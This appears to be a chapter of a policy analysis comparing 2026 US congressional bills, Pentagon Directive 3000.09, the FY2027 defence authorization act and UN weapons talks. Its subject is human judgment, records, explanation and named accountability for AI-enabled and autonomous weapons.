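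In the launcher case, people can still be held responsible because each of them controlled something. The colonel chose a road with minibuses on it, though she did not choose the minibus. The engineer decided what to tell the army about the test results. The sergeant controlled very little beyond whether the launcher stayed on after a known error. Courts and disciplinary boards can hold each of them to the decision they made, with the information they had or should have had.

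An army that wants to blame the sergeant for not pressing stop should first have to show that he could have done so in time. Exercises with planted errors, like those that could help set a minimum review time, would provide the evidence. If hardly any trained operators stop the launcher within two seconds, investigators cannot judge the sergeant's competence from his failure, and they should ask who decided to make him the last safeguard.

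## What legislators and treaty negotiators asked for in 2026

A court can judge the colonel who put a launcher on a busy road only if it has evidence of what she knew and authorised. In 2026, during the war on Iran, members of the US Congress proposed making records of both compulsory. Some also wanted a named officer to answer for every attack that involved AI. Meanwhile, UN negotiators were trying to agree on international limits. Most of the American proposals build on an existing Pentagon rule.

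### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, was issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander who decides where a weapon will operate, for how long and against what has exercised some judgment, and the Pentagon can argue that this was the appropriate level for that weapon.

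Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. They check that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or request further instructions. They also check the test plans and the legal review.

Some defensive weapons are exempt from this senior review. They must protect a base or crewed ship from very fast or very numerous attacks, operate under a person's supervision, and target objects rather than people. A Phalanx gun firing at missiles qualifies. The exemption removes only the review, so the general duty to allow for human judgment still applies.

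A captain with ten seconds to stop a missile can meet that duty by choosing when to switch the gun to automatic and posting a supervisor who can shut it off. The Patriot batteries of 2003 each had an operator at the controls, so they would probably have met it too, and a rule they could meet does little to prevent similar mistakes.

### Four bills on explanation

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on 4 June. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, is longer and stricter. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write much of the directive into law. In the House, Representative Don Beyer proposed the much shorter *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* in July.

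Kelly's bill would require a weapon to give its operators enough information about its status and "decision logic" for them to understand, oversee and control it. A Phalanx gun's decision logic is mainly a few rules about speed and heading, which a sailor can learn in training. Nobody can write out a neural network's logic in a usable form, and the heat maps used to summarise it are often wrong. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", so a manufacturer could put a confidence score on the screen and argue that nothing more was practicable.

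The bill does not specify when operators must receive this information, so they could learn it beforehand. A crew with only ten seconds could not use it otherwise. Kelly defines human responsibility partly as an understanding of the weapon's operational context gained through training.

Schiff's HALO Act would require the technology and data behind a weapon to be explainable "to the greatest extent possible" by Pentagon staff with the right security clearance. Testers and investigators fit that description better than a crew under attack. The directive already contains a similar clause without that qualifier, so the bill is slightly weaker than existing policy on this point.

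Another clause in the HALO Act would probably do more good. It requires the weapon to show its operators, in real or near-real time, the "quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". A crew can understand such a warning in a second or two. The operators who shot down the Tornado had not loaded one set of identification codes. A notice on the screen that friendly aircraft might not be able to reply would have been more informative than any explanation of how the software classified missiles.

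The Coons–Reed bill calls for "an appropriate understanding of the technology" and for displays that trained operators can readily understand. Beyer's bill contains nothing on explanation. Kelly's bill would create an office to coordinate investigations of civilian harm and responses to it, but it would not give the families of the dead a right to be told why a weapon selected its target.

### Records and near misses

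Kelly's bill and the HALO Act both call for records of target selection data, decision logic and operator actions, in enough detail for a later review. A computer can log a ten-second engagement as easily as a ten-minute one, so speed doesn't prevent this. Storing the data is harder, for example on jammers that receive far more than they can save, and so is recovering it from a weapon that destroys itself.

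Kelly's bill requires records only as far as practicable, so an army could comply by keeping a drone pilot's recording up to the moment the link failed. The HALO Act's records clause has no such limit. A drone without a link cannot send back its last ten seconds of video, so under that act the Pentagon would have to argue that the image from when the drone locked onto its target is detailed enough for a review, or stop using such drones.

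Kelly also uses the phrase "when appropriate given system design" to qualify the duties on supervision during a mission, the means of stopping the weapon, and manual control when an enemy is jamming it. A manufacturer could design a weapon that nobody can supervise and then argue that supervision was inappropriate given the design. The clauses on decision logic and records do not contain the phrase, so that argument would not work there.

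One of the more useful ideas in Kelly's bill is a central repository of incidents, modelled on the reporting systems that airlines and pilots use. The military would have to report near misses as well as accidents, including cases in which a system selected the wrong target and nobody fired. If crews caught nine false tracks for each one they shot at, two accidents would come with 18 near misses, and investigators would have 20 cases to learn from instead of two. The bill would also protect operators from reprisals for reporting that a weapon is unreliable or its display is poor.

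Reports help only if someone acts on them. The Army's own tests had shown before 2003 that Patriot could mistake aircraft for missiles. Kelly's bill partly addresses this problem by requiring the Pentagon to circulate what it learns and to brief Congress in secret at least twice a year.

### Whose name goes on the attack

Of the four bills, the HALO Act comes closest to assigning responsibility to an individual. It would require the Pentagon to identify a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI contributed to choosing the target. Because the clause covers classes of engagements, the Pentagon could name an officer once, before a mission, for every shot within set limits, so the naming would take no time during the attack.

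Schiff defines the designated commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. This is a difficulty because, for a ship's gun, that officer might be an admiral hundreds of miles away, who would also have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force. If the admiral had 60 ships and each needed one authorisation a day like the one for the harbour, an eight-hour day spent on nothing else would allow eight minutes for each. The admiral would also know less about the waters around each ship than its captain does.

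There is a good argument for holding someone as senior as an admiral accountable. Senior officers control training, staffing and the choice of equipment, which did more to cause the Patriot shootdowns than anything the operators did that night. Naming the admiral also makes it harder to put all the blame on a sergeant. But it would be fairer to hold the admiral accountable for the state of the training and the captain for the decision to switch the gun on.

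Beyer's bill is closer to this. It would require the Pentagon to identify each commander or operator responsible for authorising, supervising and terminating a use of force. In the case of the launcher that hit a minibus, the Pentagon would name the colonel for authorising the attack and the sergeant for supervising and terminating it. This matches what each of them was supposed to do, but it would make the sergeant formally responsible for stopping an attack that was over in two seconds. The Pentagon could avoid this problem by naming someone for termination only where exercises have shown that a person can stop the attack in the time available.

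Neither Kelly's bill nor the Coons–Reed bill would make it much easier to convict anyone of a war crime, since a conviction would still depend on what the person knew. Neither assigns responsibility for particular attacks. Kelly's bill defines "ultimate human responsibility" as an ability to understand, supervise and stop a weapon, which describes what the equipment must allow but does not specify who is accountable. The Coons–Reed bill leaves "personnel" responsible for developing, deploying and using these systems, which could mean thousands of people.

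| | Kelly | HALO Act | Coons–Reed | Beyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Decision logic, for operators | As far as possible, for cleared staff; live data warnings for operators | "Appropriate understanding"; clear displays | None |
| Records | Targets, logic and operators' actions, as far as practicable | Targets, logic, operators' actions and the commander's name, with no exception for what is impracticable | Test and system data | None |
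| Who answers | Nobody named | Highest-ranking officer, for each engagement or class | "Personnel" | Each person who authorises, supervises or terminates |
| Fast defences | Covered, but not prohibited if supervised | Exempt if harm to people is not foreseeable | Exempt if supervised | Exempt |

### Exemptions for speed

All four sponsors accepted that a ship or a base must be able to defend itself against missiles, but they set different limits on that defense. A Patriot battery is one example of where those differences matter.

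Beyer's bill exempts any "United States missile defense system", along with other defences against weapons used on American forces. Patriot is a missile defence system even when it fires at aircraft, so a battery that fired on a returning bomber would be exempt from all the bill's procedures. The Coons–Reed bill exempts operator-supervised weapons when they defend against fast or massed attacks by objects. This exemption is similar to the directive's but broader, because it also removes the general duty to ensure appropriate human judgment.

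The HALO Act sets stricter conditions. There must be too little time for a person to authorise each engagement, and death or serious injury must not be reasonably foreseeable. The exemption for missile defences also covers only systems used "exclusively" against incoming munitions. Patriot also shoots at aircraft, so it would have to meet the bill's full requirements. This seems right, since the 2003 failures came from confusing aircraft with missiles.

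These conditions would be awkward to apply to a ship. Its defensive system may be exempt over open water, where a falling interceptor is unlikely to hurt anyone, but would lose the exemption near a harbour town, where it could foreseeably kill people. Many of the duties concern the weapon's design, which the crew can't change as the ship nears port. A navy would therefore have to build every such system to the stricter standard, which may be what Schiff intended.

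Schiff's exemption also has a drafting fault. It lists "unmanned aircraft systems" as a separate item after the defences against munitions. Schiff presumably meant defences against drones, but read literally, the exemption could cover the drones themselves if the conditions on time and harm are met.

Kelly's bill states that nothing in it prohibits weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. This is not a real exemption, because such weapons would still need records and an understandable display, as far as practicable. The requirement is sensible, since keeping a log does not slow down an interceptor and an emergency is no reason to go without one. The bill's weakness is that it defines force as kinetic, so an adaptive jammer that disabled an airliner's navigation would fall outside its main duty on human responsibility.

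The Coons–Reed bill has a more unusual exception for weapons that nobody monitors continuously. The Secretary of Defense could field one after finding it safer and more reliable for its purpose than the supervised alternatives, unless a congressional defence committee objected within 30 days. This would be a reasonable policy if tests showed that supervisors mostly overruled correct decisions, as the Vincennes crew did. But the tests would have to match the place where the weapon would be used, and the bill leaves that comparison to the department that wants to use the weapon.

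### Ten seconds under each bill

The first case is a missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second, which leaves a ship's crew ten seconds to decide. If the gun has a supervisor, the crew would have no duties under Beyer's bill and almost none under the Coons–Reed bill. Under Kelly's bill, the navy could train the crew beforehand and have the computer keep the log. Under the HALO Act, if the defence did not qualify for the exemption, the navy could name a commander, set limits on area, time and targets, and display a warning when the radar data was poor. The commander could not judge each shot separately, so the navy would have to rely on the approval for the whole class.

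A drone that loses its link ten seconds before it reaches a lorry is a harder case, because none of the exemptions for missile defence applies. A drone travelling at 60 km/h would have about 167 metres left to fly.

| Bill | Duty | Can the drone's operators meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Manual control when the enemy is jamming | No, but the qualification about system design may excuse them |
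| HALO Act | No attack on targets that an operator has not already selected | Yes, if the pilot chose this lorry and the lock holds |
| Coons–Reed | A means for people to deactivate a system that misbehaves | No, unless commanders fit a timer and count that as enough |
| Beyer | A check of the target against something other than AI output | Yes, if the pilot did it before the link failed |

The HALO Act's clause on lost links forbids a drone to attack "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not previously selected. An operator could select "lorries" as a class before launch, and a lawyer could argue that the drone was then free to search for one. To prevent this, Schiff would have to limit the operator's selection to individual targets and what his bill calls a specific target group, such as one particular formation of tanks.

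### A second source for AI targets

Beyer's bill contains the most concrete duty for planned strikes. For five years after it became law, a commander or operator using an AI-enabled system would have to verify each target with a secondary source or with data not generated solely by AI. There is usually time for this, even with a list of 1,000 targets.

The clause might not have saved the school in Minab, because the outdated record apparently came from human analysts and a reviewer could have used it as the second source. The clause protects against false targets generated by software, but not against old data. Requiring a source that is both independent and recent would address both problems.

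The HALO Act might not cover target lists. It applies to weapon systems that use AI to generate or recommend targets, but not to systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets, or to autonomous systems that are not weapons. The Pentagon could argue that Maven is planning software and that the Act does not cover it, even though people use its output to decide what to bomb. Schiff suggests that testers could examine whether operators have enough time to reject a recommendation, but he does not require this or set a minimum like the five seconds that ARI proposed.

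Beyer's bill would also require the Pentagon to report how often the new procedures had prevented or delayed the use of force. Critics say such rules lead to deaths by slowing soldiers down, while supporters say the harm is small. With a year of figures, Congress would have better evidence on this than either side can offer now.

### The defence bill for 2027

Few stand-alone bills on military matters become law, so members of Congress usually try to get their proposals into the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets Pentagon policy each year. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its draft of the act. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely followed the Coons–Reed bill and added substantial parts of Kelly's, and the Republican majority accepted the language.

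The draft combined "appropriate levels of human judgment" with Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility". It called for supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, manual control as a fail-safe, adequate information for the people in charge, records of target selection, and the repository for failures and near misses. The HALO Act's main contribution was to require a named commander for each engagement, which neither of the bills the committee drew on does.

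Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the text essentially bans lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The strength of the ban depends on how those levels are defined. The Coons–Reed bill, from which the committee worked, defines two levels by the risk to life if a weapon fails. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk, and Level 2 covers those that pose a moderate or high risk. The definitions do not state how much more judgment a person must exercise over a Level 2 weapon, or when.

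Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the steps in Congress but found important gaps in the protection of civilians. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which the HALO Act may not cover. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, called this a "big change". The directive now governs weapons, so it largely excludes software that only proposes targets for a person to approve. Officers reviewing a target list have far more time than a ship's crew, so they could meet much stricter duties.

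The House passed its bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had agreed on, and the chairman of the House committee introduced it as the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

The section headings in its parts on procurement and research include standards for networked autonomous weapons against small drones and autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, but none mentions human judgment. This is only weak evidence that the negotiators dropped the June rules, because the Senate committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) had no such heading in those parts either. Until an act containing the rules becomes law, commanders only have to follow the directive.

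### Faster adoption and fewer testers

The same Senate draft that called for human responsibility also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. These aims can be compatible, since good testing and clear limits may let a force use a weapon more widely, but testing takes people and money. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds, while the Senate committee wanted that office to ensure that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies in realistic conditions. If the office had a third of its funding and twice as many systems to test, it would have a sixth as much money per system.

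Changes in how often weapons need checking could make this worse. Under the Coons–Reed bill, an approval would last three years and also cover a "substantially similar variant" of the weapon. That may suit a gun, but software can change weekly, and a small update may alter how it tells a minibus from a troop carrier. The HALO Act would require a new review whenever a change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings made a material difference, and Kelly's bill would require retesting after any significant software update. Either rule would be safer, but the testers would need enough staff to apply it.

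The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the Senate committee would permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, which could be the first new one since the United States re-established Space Command in 2019. Its duties would include training, doctrine and helping the services' systems work together.

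A single command could improve accountability if it set one standard for logs and trained every crew on the known faults of its weapons. The Army and the Navy ran Patriot and Aegis very differently, with different results. But a single command could also blur responsibility. If one command writes the doctrine and another orders the attack, each can blame the other for a mistake, and the HALO Act's test of "operational or administrative" authority might apply to officers in both. Congress would need to specify which command answers for the training and which for the decision to fire.

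### The UN weapons talks

An American law would not bind the Russian unit that sent an experimental drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Governments seeking rules that bind both countries have mostly relied on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

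In 2019 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted guiding principles on autonomous weapons. The principles state that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because no one can transfer accountability to a machine, and that such weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command. Requiring a chain of command is less specific than requiring a named officer. A state could meet the principle even if its investigators, courts and generals all disagreed about who in the chain was accountable.

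The experts' 2025 draft was more specific. It set limits on each mission and rules on deactivating a weapon, and called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The ship's captain who authorised six interceptors for half an hour would have met nearly all of this before the first missile appeared. During the attack, the supervisor needed only a working stop button. The drone without a link could meet the deactivation rules with a timer, although nobody could call off the attack in its final ten seconds.

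The draft would be less useful to people who want an explanation. Limits on area and time restrict what a weapon can do, but they do not show why it selected one vehicle over another. Explaining that selection would require a state to keep records and let someone outside the unit examine them.

Governments disagreed about how far to go. Russia has long argued in the talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient if states apply it properly. The United States has preferred the word "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 working paper for the talks, it argued that what matters is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. An air-defence system that fires automatically at missiles can meet that standard without anyone controlling individual shots.

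Most states wanted more, and in December 2024, 166 of them voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The General Assembly can pass such a resolution by majority, but under the weapons convention a single state's objection can block a decision, even if 166 states support it.

Negotiators weakened the experts' draft in September 2026. In November the convention's members decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". JURIST reported that this fell short of a mandate for a treaty. An "instrument" could be a binding protocol or a political declaration, and because members must agree by consensus, the most reluctant state can choose between them. If Russia and the United States keep their positions, the most likely result is something close to Directive 3000.09, which would require human judgment without defining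 how much.

Countries that want stricter rules could negotiate a treaty outside the consensus talks, as countries did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. That treaty would set clearer duties, but the states with the most advanced weapons would probably not join, at least at first. Countries could instead use the consensus talks to press for requirements that do not slow a defender's response, such as written limits before each mission and an automatic log of every engagement. A government could still object that logs might reveal secrets to an enemy, but it would find it harder to argue that keeping them would let a missile through.
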